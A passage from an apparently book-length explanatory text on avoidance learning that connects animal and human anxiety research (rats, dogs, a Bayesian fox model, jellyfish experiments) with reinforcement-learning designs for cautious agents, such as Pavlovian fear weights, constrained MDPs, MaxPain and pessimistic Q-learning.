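The light becomes less frightening with each successful jump because it no longer leads to a shock. Its value settles at −1, the penalty for jumping, and the error for a jump becomes −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0. Under Mowrer's theory, jumping should now fade because little fear is left to relieve. In an actor-critic, however, an error of zero leaves the actor's strong preference for jumping unchanged, so the rat keeps jumping even though it is nearly calm.

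A rat that hesitates to jump also learns not to hesitate. A few seconds after the light comes on, it enters a state that it has rarely visited since it learned to jump, so the state still has a value of −10. Entering it produces a prediction error of 0 − 10 − (−1) = −9, even if the experimenter has disconnected the shock.

Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues (2008), in *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning*, modelled an experiment in which rodents first received shocks they could not avoid. The experimenters then gave them access to the safe side and turned off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner, although there were no longer any shocks to avoid. They kept jumping for many more trials, but after 270 they were staying put past the time when the shock used to come.

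The model explains both why avoidance persists and why it eventually stops. According to Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, an animal occasionally jumps late and spends time in a state it fears. When no shock comes, the value of that state rises and the animal stays there more often, so its jumps come later and later until they stop. Myers, Smith and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reproduce how rats learn and then lose a habit of pressing a lever to avoid shocks.

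Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment that gave Mowrer's theory a harder test. Dogs learned to jump a barrier when a buzzer sounded, and the experimenters then extinguished their fear of the buzzer. The dogs still jumped when it sounded, long after the shock device was permanently off. An actor-critic model can allow for this because it stores the preference for jumping separately from the value of the buzzer. It also predicts that the jumping will eventually stop, since every unnecessary jump now produces an error of −1. How long that takes depends on how tiring the jump is, so the model is hard to refute unless an experimenter measures or varies the effort.

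Rats can also learn to avoid shocks that arrive at fixed intervals without warning. Defenders of two-factor theory reply that the passage of time acts as the warning. This explanation is plausible, but it makes fear harder to observe and the theory harder to test.

In anxiety disorders, avoidance does not seem to wear off as it does in rodents, and it often grows. Moutoussis and colleagues argued in 2018 that avoidance cannot explain this growth by itself. Suppose someone thinks a café has a 20% chance of being harmless, and that a dangerous café would bring ridicule on half of all visits. After one visit without ridicule, the chance that it is harmless rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. Avoiding the café provides no evidence, so it leaves the estimate unchanged. Few people avoid what they fear every time while a disorder is developing, so the fear should shrink, however slowly.

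They suggest that some people treat a harmless visit as a near miss, much as a gambler who needs a six may take a five as a sign that a six is coming. A person who felt anxious in the café may conclude that humiliation was close. This could explain why fear grows even when no harm occurs, but it is still a hypothesis, and they propose experiments to test it.

### False alarms worth having

Some avoidance that looks excessive is correct. A smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast is annoying, but people can die if it misses a fire, so a good detector gives many false alarms. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applied this smoke-detector principle to the body's defences.

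The right threshold for fleeing again depends on how much worse the harm is than the escape. If an animal loses 1 unit of energy or other resources by fleeing, which always works, and the equivalent of 100 units if caught, it should flee whenever the chance of capture is above 1%. When that chance is 2%, an animal that flees 100 times loses 100 units, though there was no danger on about 98 of those occasions. An animal that stays all 100 times loses 200 units on average.

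A high rate of false alarms is therefore poor evidence of over-avoidance. Fleeing is a mistake only when the real chance of danger is below 1%. If that chance is one in a thousand, staying has an expected loss of 0.1, and each flight loses 0.9 more than that.

Being too calm can also be harmful. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, cite studies in which people who were not prone to anxiety had worse long-term survival than people who were moderately prone to it, partly because of accidents in early adulthood. They accept the smoke-detector principle but point out that it does not explain why only a minority of people develop anxiety disorders. It also does not explain how an animal learns how likely danger is.

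### The fox that stops digging

Meacham and Bergstrom model this learning with a fox that comes across one burrow after another. Each burrow contains either a rabbit, worth 1, or a badger, worth −1. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three quarters in a bad one, so digging yields an average of 0.5 per burrow in the good environment and −0.5 in the bad one. The fox can also walk away, which is worth 0, but then it doesn't find out what was inside. It has a 5% chance of dying between burrows from unrelated causes, so later rewards count for less.

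The fox initially thinks the two environments are equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad and each rabbit divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the difference between the two counts. The table shows what the fox should believe and what it can expect from digging.

| Badgers minus rabbits | Belief that the environment is bad | Expected gain from the next burrow | Expected gain from continuing to dig |
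|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.40 | −0.13 |

After finding one badger, the fox expects to lose on the next burrow, but it should still dig. If the environment turns out to be good, the fox can profit from it for the rest of its life, and if it is bad, the fox will soon find out and stop. Once burrows with badgers outnumber those without by two, the small chance of a good environment is no longer worth the risk. The fox then stops digging, and because it learns nothing more about the environment, it never starts again.

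Meacham and Bergstrom calculated what a population of such foxes would believe after 20 burrows. In the good environment, 11.1% wrongly thought the environment was probably bad. In the bad environment, only 0.2% wrongly thought it was probably good. The difference arises because a fox that is too optimistic keeps digging and meets more badgers, while one that is too pessimistic has stopped digging and so collects no more evidence.

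In the good environment, the chance that badgers ever take the lead is 1/3, and the chance that they then extend it to two is also 1/3. Multiplying these gives the larger figure, 1/9 or 11.1%. More than half of the foxes for which badgers reach a lead of two found badgers in their first two burrows.

More optimism would leave the foxes worse off on average. A fox that kept going until badgers led by three would lose an average of 0.13 from the point where it should have stopped. If half of all foxes live in each environment, about nine in ten of those that stop are right to do so. The tenth has the same evidence and has reasoned just as well. It over-avoids, giving up 0.5 per burrow, but no learning rule could have spared it without making the other nine lose more than it gained.

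The share of foxes that wrongly give up digging depends on how much the future matters. If the fox's risk of dying were 1% per burrow instead of 5%, it would be worth digging until it had found four more badgers than rabbits, and only one fox in 81 would wrongly give up. The result also depends on the environment staying the same. If badgers sometimes moved away, never checking again would no longer be the best rule. Meacham and Bergstrom leave changing environments for later work.

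In a second version of the model, the fox can listen at the burrow before it digs. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in the good environment but only slightly louder in the bad one. The penalty for meeting a badger is now 19, so the fox should dig only if the chance of a badger is below 5%. The same asymmetry appears, but it is weaker: 8.8% of foxes in the good environment end up too wary, and 4.5% in the bad one end up too bold. Because the fox hears sounds even at burrows it leaves alone, it can eventually correct its mistake. An unlucky run of sounds can also make it too fearful even if it never meets a badger. This version is therefore an exception to the argument that avoiding a danger provides no evidence about it.

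Jerker Denrell and James March described a similar bias in 2001 and called it the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, hot or cold. Learners who repeat what has worked and drop what has failed will underrate options that vary a lot, because such options are more likely to disappoint at the start. They may seem to dislike risk even if they care only about the average outcome. Some engineers add risk aversion on purpose, which can make the bias worse. Meacham and Bergstrom showed that the effect persists even when the learner follows the best possible rule.

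The same lack of evidence can make an animal too passive. Lloyd and Dayan discuss dogs that received inescapable shocks and later made little attempt to escape when they could. An animal that expects every action to fail has no reason to try one, so it does not discover that escape has become possible.

### A robot with a phobia

The agent in Howard's simulation, whose route planner adds a penalty for bad memories, shows similar avoidance. It can see all the food on its grid but cannot tell which pieces are poisonous, and it forms a bad memory when it eats poison or finds little or nothing to eat. Eaten food reappears in a random place, so a bad memory can mark a spot that no longer has poison.

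Howard documents two decisions in which the agent travelled farther than necessary for food. In one, it took 12 moves to reach its food when a 10-move route was available. In the other, it went to food five moves away when there was other food four moves away. Howard calls these choices phobic because the agent makes them without wavering, to keep away from places it remembers as bad.

The logged numbers only partly support this account. In the first case, the chosen route had a total penalty of 20.2, of which 8.2 came from bad memories. The shorter route had more bad memories along it, but if the planner had given them the same weight, its penalty would have been about 19.4 and the agent should have taken it. In the second case, the same calculation gives 8.0 for the nearer food and 7.8 for the farther, which fits the account. It is also uncertain whether either detour was a mistake, since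 poison does great harm in this simulation and one or two extra moves may be a reasonable precaution.

A constructed example like this can show that such avoidance is possible. But Howard placed rocks on the grid to force long journeys and presented only one type of simulation, without comparing agents with stronger and weaker memories, so the example cannot show how often robots would develop such habits or how much they would hurt the robots' performance.

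The fox model is just as artificial, but it supports a broader claim. Any learner that gets evidence about an option mainly by trying it, and stops trying it when it looks bad, can make the same mistake. The model's conclusion follows from its stated assumptions, and Meacham and Bergstrom found that the pattern generally held when they varied the numbers. We cannot tell from the model how many anxious people became anxious in this way.

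### Getting out of the trap

Exposure therapy gives patients the evidence they have missed by avoiding what they fear. In one common form, a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder gradually enters a feared situation without carrying out the usual protective rituals. The 2008 model of avoidance included a version of this treatment, in which the shock was turned off and the simulated animal could no longer jump, so it had to pass through every state it feared. The treatment only had to reduce the fear enough for the animal to start exploring again, and ordinary experience then removed the remaining fear.

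Brown, Price and Dombrovski (2023), in *Anxiety as a disorder of uncertainty*, likewise argue that exposure therapy corrects faulty decisions about when to explore. They cite studies in which patients who avoided more before treatment responded less well, even after controlling for symptom severity, and in which avoidance declined before other symptoms did. They also report that exposure therapy is only moderately effective, and that getting patients to take part in the exposures at all is a major barrier. Drugs and brain stimulation intended to strengthen learning during the sessions have not consistently helped.

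Exposure is also a bad idea when the danger is real. If someone forced every pessimistic fox to resume digging, the foxes would be worse off on average, because nine in ten of them do live among badgers. A therapist can recommend exposure to cafés because the therapist knows they are safe, even though the patient doubts it. An engineer who knows that a robot's map is out of date has the same advantage, but an engineer who has no better information than the robot's map provides does not.

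Without that knowledge, an engineer can make an agent try avoided options at a fixed low rate. Ordinary softmax exploration tries them too rarely. At a temperature of 1, an agent choosing between an option worth 0 and one it values at −10 will try the feared option about once in 22,000 choices. Suppose every fox that has stopped digging must dig at one burrow in 20. In a bad environment, this reduces the fox's average payoff by only 0.025 per burrow. But a wrongly pessimistic fox needs two such digs on average before it becomes willing to dig freely again. That takes about 40 burrows, and the average fox lives for only 20. More frequent sampling would help it recover sooner but increase the losses of foxes in bad environments. If a single mistake can destroy the agent, any such sampling should be done in a simulator.

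Howard proposes something similar for robots that will not leave familiar ground. The robot would receive a bonus for gaining information, and after waiting too long it would have to take the safest available step into unknown territory, then a few more. It would also lower its estimate of risk in areas that had proved harmless. Howard does not report a test of these remedies, and they could fail because the robot is allowed to cancel the forced step if the predicted risk is too high, and a phobic robot overestimates risk.

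Information from others is often the least risky remedy. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a patient they call Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone there was very well dressed and that people would mock her looks. She stood out of sight for an hour and recorded what the customers wore. Most were casually dressed and came to no harm, which gave her the courage to start going in. A fox that had stopped digging at a belief of 0.90 could benefit in the same way. If it then saw another fox find a rabbit nearby, its belief would fall to 0.75 and it would dig again, without having taken any risk itself.

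The information has to apply to the learner, though. Susie could reasonably expect to be treated like the other customers, but a small robot learns little from watching a large one cross a stream. Fear also spreads this way. Krypotos and colleagues note that people can become afraid of dogs by watching a frightened person or by hearing that dogs often attack. In an experiment they describe, people learned to group arbitrary symbols together and then received shocks after one of them. They then avoided the other symbols in its group, although no shock had followed those. Robots that learn from each other's reports could pick up false alarms in the same way, and if they all kept away, none would collect the evidence to correct the mistake.

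## Automatic withdrawal and a separate memory for punishment

The rats that jumped and the foxes that stopped digging had learned from the consequences of their actions, but animals also have defences that don't require such learning. A prediction of harm can make an animal freeze or draw back whether or not this helps, just as chicks run after a retreating food cup because they predict food. These Pavlovian responses are fast and often right, but they compete with what the animal has learned about its actions and sometimes override it when they shouldn't.

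### Four combinations of acting and waiting

Psychologists measure this competition with the version of the go/no-go task used in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012). On each trial, the participant sees one of four pictures and either presses a button or does nothing. With two of the pictures, the participant can win money, and with the other two, lose it. In each pair, the correct response is to press for one picture and do nothing for the other, and participants learn which is which by trial and error.

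| Condition | Correct response | Response that the prediction encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Go to win | Press | Press |
| No-go to win | Wait | Press |
| Go to avoid | Press | Wait |
| No-go to avoid | Wait | Wait |

*Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act* used 240 trials, in which the correct response won money or avoided a loss 80% of the time and a wrong response did so 20% of the time. These odds are the same in all four conditions, so an agent that learned only from consequences would find them equally hard, but people don't. *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning* used painful shocks as the punishment, and its participants were right on 81.1% of go-to-win trials but only 65.1% of no-go-to-win trials. Accuracy in both avoid conditions fell in between, so in this study the prospect of money distorted people's choices more than the prospect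 of pain.

The distortion can affect how people respond or how they learn. *Catecholaminergic challenge uncovers distinct Pavlovian and instrumental mechanisms of motivated (in)action* separated these two biases by fitting models to each person's choices. People with a strong response bias pressed more often for win pictures than for avoid pictures from the first trial. People with a strong learning bias were quick to learn to press for a reward but slow to learn to press to prevent a loss. An engineer who found the same fault in a robot would need to know which bias caused it, because only a learning bias corrupts the robot's stored values.

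### Two learners and a weight on fear

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, asked whether automatic withdrawal could make an agent safer while it explores. Their model, Pavlovian avoidance learning, has two learners. The instrumental learner is an ordinary Q-learner that adds up rewards and punishments on one scale. The Pavlovian learner ignores rewards and predicts only pain, p:

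p = −min(r, 0)

Vₚ(s) ← Vₚ(s) + η[p + γVₚ(s′) − Vₚ(s)]

Vₚ is positive, and a higher Vₚ means that the agent expects more pain from that state onwards. The agent then scores each action by mixing the two predictions:

score of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωVₚ(s)

score of any other action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a)

The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much fear counts. A softmax rule turns the scores into choices.

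Suppose a step forward has a Q of 0.6, a step back has a Q of 0.2, and Vₚ is 0.5. With ω at 0, the agent clearly prefers to go forward. With ω at 0.5, going forward scores 0.30 and going back scores 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, so the agent slightly prefers to go back. With ω at 0.9, the scores are 0.06 and 0.47. The preference switches at ω ≈ 0.44.

The agent can keep ω fixed or let it vary with uncertainty. In the flexible version,

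ω = min(cα, 1)

where α is associability, the running average of the size of recent prediction errors, and c is a scaling factor. An agent that is often surprised gives fear more weight, and as it learns its way around, the weight falls.

This measure of uncertainty is easy to compute but crude, because it ignores whether a surprise was good or bad. In the first simulated maze, c was 6.5 and each new error contributed 6% of the running average. Stepping on a painful square for the first time (r = −0.1) would raise an agent's ω from 0 to 0.04, while finding the goal for the first time (r = 1) would raise it from 0 to 0.39. The pleasant surprise therefore adds ten times as much weight to fear. The agent also starts with an associability of 0, so its first steps are no more cautious than those of an ordinary Q-learner.

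### Crossing a painful maze

Mahajan and colleagues first tried the model in a small grid world. The agent started in one corner and had to reach a goal worth 1 in the opposite corner, with painful squares worth −0.1 in between. One move in ten went sideways by accident. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured safety by the agent's total pain and efficiency by its total number of steps.

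With ω fixed at 0.5, the agent incurred less pain than an ordinary Q-learner but took more steps. With ω fixed at 0.9, it did badly on both measures. It withdrew so strongly that it failed to head for the goal, and since an episode ended only at the goal, it wandered and kept incurring pain. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with ω at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω was high early on and later settled at 0.42.

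ω did not fall further because the accidental sideways moves kept producing prediction errors, even when the agent knew the maze well. With c at 6.5, an average error of 0.065 is enough to hold ω at 0.42. An agent in a permanently noisy environment would therefore stay fearful even if the noise were harmless. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that associability cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

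The comparison also favoured the flexible agent. The researchers searched for the settings of c and of the averaging rate that gave the best combination of pain and steps in each maze, but the main comparison included only three fixed values of ω, none of them between 0.1 and 0.5. They claim only that some settings of the flexible rule ease the trade-off, and they show that nearby settings also work. In three further environments, one with a moving predator that killed the agent on contact, the best fixed ω differed from one environment to the next, which is a good reason not to rely on a single fixed value. But the flexible rule also needed retuning for each environment, so a designer would still have to know roughly how large the surprises will be.

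The agent also had a lot of help with withdrawing in the mazes. To decide which moves counted as withdrawal, the researchers first trained an agent in the same maze with only the punishments present. A reviewer pointed out that such an agent would have to meet a vast amount of danger before learning to avoid it. Mahajan and colleagues reply that evolution has done this training for animals. A robot has no such history, so its designers would have to do the training in a simulator or write the withdrawal moves by hand.

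### Rewards the agent never finds

A constant fear bias changes what the agent learns as well as what it does. Mahajan and colleagues showed this in a T-shaped maze with a reward of 0.1 on the left and a reward of 1 on the right, behind a patch of painful squares. Even the safest path through the patch had a penalty of at least 0.5, so after discounting, the right-hand goal was only slightly better. An agent with no fear bias went to each goal about equally often. As the researchers increased ω, the agent went right less often, and the squares leading to the larger reward no longer acquired high values because the agent had too little experience of that side to learn their value.

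Mahajan and colleagues count this as a success because the agent gave up a larger reward to limit its losses. But the right-hand goal was better even after subtracting the pain, so by the agent's own objective this was a small case of over-avoidance. Their interpretation is more persuasive if the actual harm is greater than the pain values used, as it might be when an injury could end the agent's learning.

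In another maze, three routes of different lengths led to the goal, and only the longest was free of pain. Raising ω made the agent safer up to about 0.7. Beyond that, it kept to the painless squares and spent so long looking for the goal that random slips caused it more pain in total. In a third test, the goal moved to a different corner halfway through training. The agent with ω fixed at 0.5 kept to its old habits, while the flexible agent found the new goal efficiently.

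### Touching jellyfish

The researchers then looked for a flexible fear bias in people. Twenty-eight volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets saw 240 jellyfish, one at a time, in four colours. They could touch each jellyfish or pull their hand back, and then received either a painful electric shock or nothing. One colour was safer to touch and another was safer to withdraw from. For these two colours, the safer response led to a shock 20% of the time and the other response 80% of the time. The remaining two colours gave a shock half the time whatever the volunteer did. After 120 trials, one of these remaining colours also became safer to touch and the other safer to withdraw from.

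If fear encourages withdrawal, people are likely to pull back from jellyfish they ought to touch, and to pull back faster than they reach out. If uncertainty controls the fear, both effects should weaken as the jellyfish become more predictable.

A person who chose perfectly from the start would receive 66 shocks on average, and one who chose at random would receive 120. The volunteers averaged 89, so they did learn. But the direct measures of fear showed no significant effect. The bias towards withdrawal narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.0504), and its decline between the second and fourth quarters of the experiment was far from significant (p = 0.76). For reaction times, the corresponding values were p = 0.09 and p = 0.15. Mahajan and colleagues consider these measures too noisy because they do not distinguish fearful withdrawals from exploratory ones. The team also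 recorded brain activity, muscle activity and sweating, but the volunteers' movements spoiled the recordings.

The evidence for flexible fear comes instead from comparing four models. The scores below estimate how badly each model would predict new data, so lower is better.

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from shocks | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
| With a general preference for one response | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
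| With that preference and a fixed fear bias | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
| With that preference and a flexible fear bias | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

The largest improvement came from including a general preference for reaching out, which most volunteers had and which was unrelated to fear. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, a 2026 study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, found a similar preference in the go/no-go task. Participants preferred pictures that called for a press, even after accounting for what they had won. For choices, adding a fixed fear bias improved the score by only 12 points, and making the bias flexible improved it by another 84.

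This is reasonable evidence that the bias changed during the experiment, but much weaker evidence that uncertainty changed it. The jellyfish only became more predictable, so a bias that wore off with practice could have produced much the same data. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable.

### Would heavier punishment do the same?

A reviewer of the paper by Mahajan and colleagues objected that an ordinary Q-learner might have crossed the mazes just as safely if it had given every punishment more weight. The researchers had not tried this, but they conceded that greater sensitivity to punishment might produce similar behaviour, and they do not argue that a separate fear system is necessary. They think Pavlovian fear may be how the brain gives punishment more weight. Their reason is that the circuits for Pavlovian fear are well known,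 whereas brain-imaging studies have not reliably located a general sensitivity to punishment.

Rearranging the scores shows why the two explanations are so close. The agent prefers an action to withdrawing when

Q(action) − Q(withdrawal) > [ω / (1 − ω)] Vₚ

so in a single choice, the fear bias has the same effect as an extra penalty on staying. With ω at 0.5, the penalty equals Vₚ, and with ω at 0.9, it is nine times Vₚ. The formula also confirms another of the reviewer's objections. Unless ω is 1, the penalty is finite, so a large enough reward will always tempt the agent into danger, even if the danger is death. The model limits the build-up of pain, but it is not safe in any strict sense.

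The explanations differ when withdrawal is the more dangerous choice. If a jellyfish is safer to touch and a shock counts as −1, touching is worth −0.2 and pulling back −0.8. Doubling the punishment doubles the difference and makes the right choice easier, whereas a fear bias makes it harder. Suppose two people have both learned these values and both have an ω of 0.5. The first has mostly touched this jellyfish and expects a shock about 30% of the time, so pulling back scores −0.40 + 0.15 = −0.25, which is still worse than −0.10 for touching. The second has always pulled back and expects a shock 80% of the time, so pulling back scores −0.40 + 0.40 = 0 and beats touching. Pulling back leads to more shocks, which maintain the fear that makes this person pull back again.

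Giving punishment more weight therefore cannot explain the jellyfish results. In a task without rewards, it has the same effect as making choices less random, and all four models already fit the randomness to each person. The researchers' concession applies mainly to the mazes.

They also simulated a maze in which withdrawal was the harmful choice. The agent started in a painful place and could either move to a goal or stay still, which prolonged the pain. With a constant fear bias, it often failed to reach the goal within the 100 steps allowed and suffered more pain than an agent with no fear. The flexible agent overcame its fear and reached the goal. The researchers compare the stuck agent to people with chronic pain who are afraid to move even though movement would help, and to an experiment in which a quarter of the rats froze instead of learning to escape a shock.

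### Preferring what is predictable

Prediction errors can make an agent cautious without a separate fear system. In 2013, Clement Gehring and Doina Precup proposed that an agent should favour actions whose results it can predict, which they called controllable. As Mahajan and Seymour explain, the agent keeps a controllability score C for each action, equal to minus the average size of its prediction errors. After every step it updates the score,

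C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − η[|δ| + C(s, a)]

and then chooses actions according to Q plus a multiple of C. If one action has a Q of 1.0 and an average error of 0.5, and another has a Q of 0.8 and an average error of 0.1, an agent that gives C a weight of 1 scores them 0.5 and 0.7 and takes the second.

The method takes little computation, and it starts to steer the agent away from erratic places before the agent knows whether they are bad. But it treats unpredictability as danger. A robot using it would avoid a harmless patch of loose gravel, while only the effect of damage on Q would steer it away from a machine that damaged it in exactly the same way every time. In Pavlovian avoidance learning, uncertainty instead determines how much the prediction of pain counts, so an agent that has never suffered pain in an erratic place has no reason to withdraw from it.

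### An allowance for harm

A designer who wants a firmer limit can use the ceiling on expected harm described earlier, which engineers call a constrained Markov decision process. With r for the reward at each step and c for the harm, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and b is the budget. Suppose each day a delivery robot can take a short route, with a reward of 10 and damage of 4, take a long route, with a reward of 6 and damage of 1, or stay at home, with no reward or damage. If its budget is 2 per day, its best policy is to take the short route one day in three and the long route otherwise, which earns an average of 7.3 a day and uses the whole budget. If the reward for the short route then rises to 1,000, the robot will take it half the time and stay at home otherwise,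 so the damage still averages 2 a day. An agent that subtracted a fixed penalty for damage, or had a fixed ω below 1, would now take the short route nearly every time.

Unlike the fear bias, the budget limits harm no matter how large the reward is. But someone has to measure the harm and choose the budget b. With a budget of 0.5, the robot would stay at home half the time and take the long route otherwise. That would be over-avoidance if the damage were cheap to repair, and the mistake would not show up in the mathematics. The budget also doesn't make learning safe, because a robot that has never tried the short route has no experience from which to estimate the damage there.

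Mahajan and Seymour suggest that the brain may approximate such a budget with separate systems, one that pursues reward and another that limits pain. On this view, Pavlovian fear enforces a soft version of the limit.

### A learner that looks for pain

MaxPain, which Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour introduced in 2017, takes the separation further. It splits every outcome into a reward and a punishment and gives each to its own Q-learner. The reward learner updates its values as if the agent will take the best action next, as in standard Q-learning, while the punishment learner updates its values as if the agent will take the most painful one. To act, the agent combines the reward-seeking policy with the opposite of the pain-seeking policy.

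The odd assumption about pain makes the agent respond to danger from further away. Suppose hitting a wall has a penalty of 0.5 and γ is 0.9. An ordinary learner assigns no penalty to driving right up to the wall, because it can still turn away at the last moment. The punishment learner values a move to the square beside the wall at −0.45 and the move before that at about −0.41, so the agent keeps its distance.

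Jiexin Wang, Elfwing and Eiji Uchibe later built a version with deep neural networks for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that found its way through mazes with a camera and a laser rangefinder. Mahajan and Seymour report that learning early to avoid pain helped the robot to reach its goals later. In these systems, the two learners mostly developed independently, and the robot combined their outputs when it chose an action. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang and Uchibe let each learner influence the other throughout training. The reward-seeking policy starts from the preferences of the pain-avoiding policy and departs from them only as far as the expected reward justifies. If two moves have the same expected reward and the pain-avoiding policy favours the first by nine to one, the reward-seeking policy does too.

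Wang and Uchibe tested this method on a simulated TurtleBot in three mazes, with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for each collision. A standard deep Q-learner took the longest routes and had the most collisions. A learner with a single set of values and a less extreme view of its future actions collided less but also took long routes. An earlier version with separate learners found short routes, but its collision rate was erratic in the hardest maze. The new version learned a little more slowly at first, then took short routes with a steadier collision rate. Here, using separate learners did not make the robot less efficient than an ordinary learner. However, Wang and Uchibe tuned the new method for this study and took the settings for the other methods from earlier work, which may have given the new method an advantage.

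In their smaller experiments, one learner's influence on the other could cause problems. Early in training, the reward-seeking policy could come to strongly favor a shortcut before the agent had learned about the dangers along it. Knowledge of those dangers then failed to spread, and the agent kept taking the shortcut. Mixing some randomness into each policy's influence on the other prevented this. The punishment learner also had too few collisions to learn from as the agent got better at avoiding them, much like the deep Q-learners that forgot about the cliffs. Giving each learner its own replay buffer helped.

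Wang and Uchibe contrast their approach with constrained methods, which try to prevent failures. Their approach has to learn from failures, which is acceptable for a robot that might bump into a wall but not for one that might fall down a staircase.

### What later rewards cannot erase

An ordinary Q-learner stores one number for each action, so a large reward can hide a punishment. If a square hurts the agent by 0.1 but leads to a reward of 1, its value is positive and doesn't show that the square hurts. If the reward then moves elsewhere, the agent has to relearn that the square is best avoided, while an agent with a separate memory for punishment already has that information stored. *On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (Dulberg and Cohen, 2025) compared the two designs in grid worlds that changed over time. Agents with separate modules for pleasure and pain outperformed agents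 with a single set of values, because they could raise some values and lower others without interference.

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, tested how much a memory of pain helps an agent whose simulated body wears out. The agent stores two numbers for each kind of work, its reward and its pain, and picks the combination with the highest reward whose pain stays under a ceiling. Each body wears at its own rate, which the agent can discover only by damaging the body.

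One simulation modeled the knees of 2,000 floor layers. Workers who felt no pain worked until age 55.2 on average. Those who felt pain but forgot it by the next working period lasted only a year longer, while those who remembered it lasted until 59.6. The workers who forgot left heavy work when it hurt but returned once the pain stopped, on average 6.6 times in a career, whereas those who remembered never returned. Workers who spared their knees from the first day lasted until 61.5, but they gave up well-paid work that many of their bodies could have tolerated, and they produced less than the workers who remembered pain.

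The benefit was larger in a simulated fleet of machines, each unable to tolerate one kind of work. Trained agents with both a pain signal and a memory wrecked 15% of the machines. Without the memory, they wrecked 53%, nearly the same as the 55% without any signal. The 15% figure is for agents trained without extra randomness in their choices. With the default amount of randomness, they wrecked 38%.

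A simulated care robot, by contrast, did worse with the memory. It served for 51 months if it ignored its pain signal and for 323 months if it responded to the current signal, but adding a memory shortened its service by 34 months. The robot did not need to remember because it could already work out the strain of every activity from its motors. Maass concludes that a pain signal is worth having where individuals cannot predict their own weak points and where harm is easy to avoid but serious if ignored.

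### When the danger has gone

Mahajan and colleagues call the separate fear memory "un-erasable", but it is protected only from rewards. In their equations, each painless visit to a place with no danger ahead reduces Vₚ by a fraction η. In the mazes η was 0.1, so about seven such visits halve the fear. But the fear makes the agent less likely to visit, as pessimism did for the foxes. A large reward nearby can draw an ordinary Q-learner back to a place it has learned to avoid, and a separate memory of punishment is designed to weaken that pull.

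The flexible ω may also lead an agent back to a place it has been avoiding. If associability is a single average for the whole environment, as the published formula suggests, an agent that keeps to familiar ground will soon have few surprises. Its ω will then fall, and it will become more willing to try the avoided place. That would help if the danger was gone. But ω would fall without any new evidence about the place itself, so the agent would also become bolder near a danger that was still there. None of the simulated mazes included a danger that disappeared, so it is not known how well the flexible agent would cope.

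Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, models an injured animal that cannot directly observe the state of its wound. Probing the wound hurts, but it lets the animal learn whether the limb still needs protection. An animal that gets too little of this information may keep guarding an injury that has healed, and Mahajan proposes this as one route from an ordinary injury to chronic pain.

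## Expecting to fail at avoiding danger later

Anxious people often avoid things that are several steps away from any harm. Someone who dreads public speaking may turn down an invitation to a conference six months ahead, even though they could accept and withdraw later. In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) argue that this is puzzling, because a danger that a person can avoid later should hardly matter now. In their example, pedestrians can reliably avoid cars by obeying the signals, so staying indoors gives them little extra protection. Zorowitz and colleagues propose that anxious people act early because they don't trust themselves to avoid the danger when the time comes.

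### How doubt spreads danger backwards

Ordinary Q-learning takes a "max" over the agent's next actions, which amounts to assuming that the agent will choose well later. A reward therefore raises the value of all the states that lead to it, while an avoidable harm doesn't lower the value of earlier states, because the best action is to avoid the harm.

Zorowitz and colleagues replaced this assumption with a rule that the engineer Chris Gaskett published in 2003, called β-pessimistic Q-learning:

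V(s) = (1 − β) max Q(s, a) + β min Q(s, a)

δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

The pessimism weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent assumes that its later choices will be the worst available rather than the best. With β at 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. In the anxiety model, the agent expects to make mistakes later, but it actually takes the action with the highest Q at every step.

Suppose a corridor ends in a trap with a reward of −10, and γ is 1. At every point, the agent can either take another step towards the trap or leave by a side door with a reward of 0. One step from the trap, leaving is worth 0 and going on is worth −10, so the state has a value of −10β. Two steps away, going on leads to a state worth −10β, so the value is −10β². At d steps, it is −10βᵈ, because the agent would have to make d bad choices in a row to reach the trap.

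The last column of the table shows how close to the trap the agent will go for a single reward of 2.

| β | Value 1 step away | 2 steps away | 3 steps away | Closest state it will enter for a reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 step away |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.025 | −0.001 | 1 step away |
| 0.5 | −5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 3 steps away |
| 0.9 | −9 | −8.1 | −7.29 | 16 steps away |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 | None |

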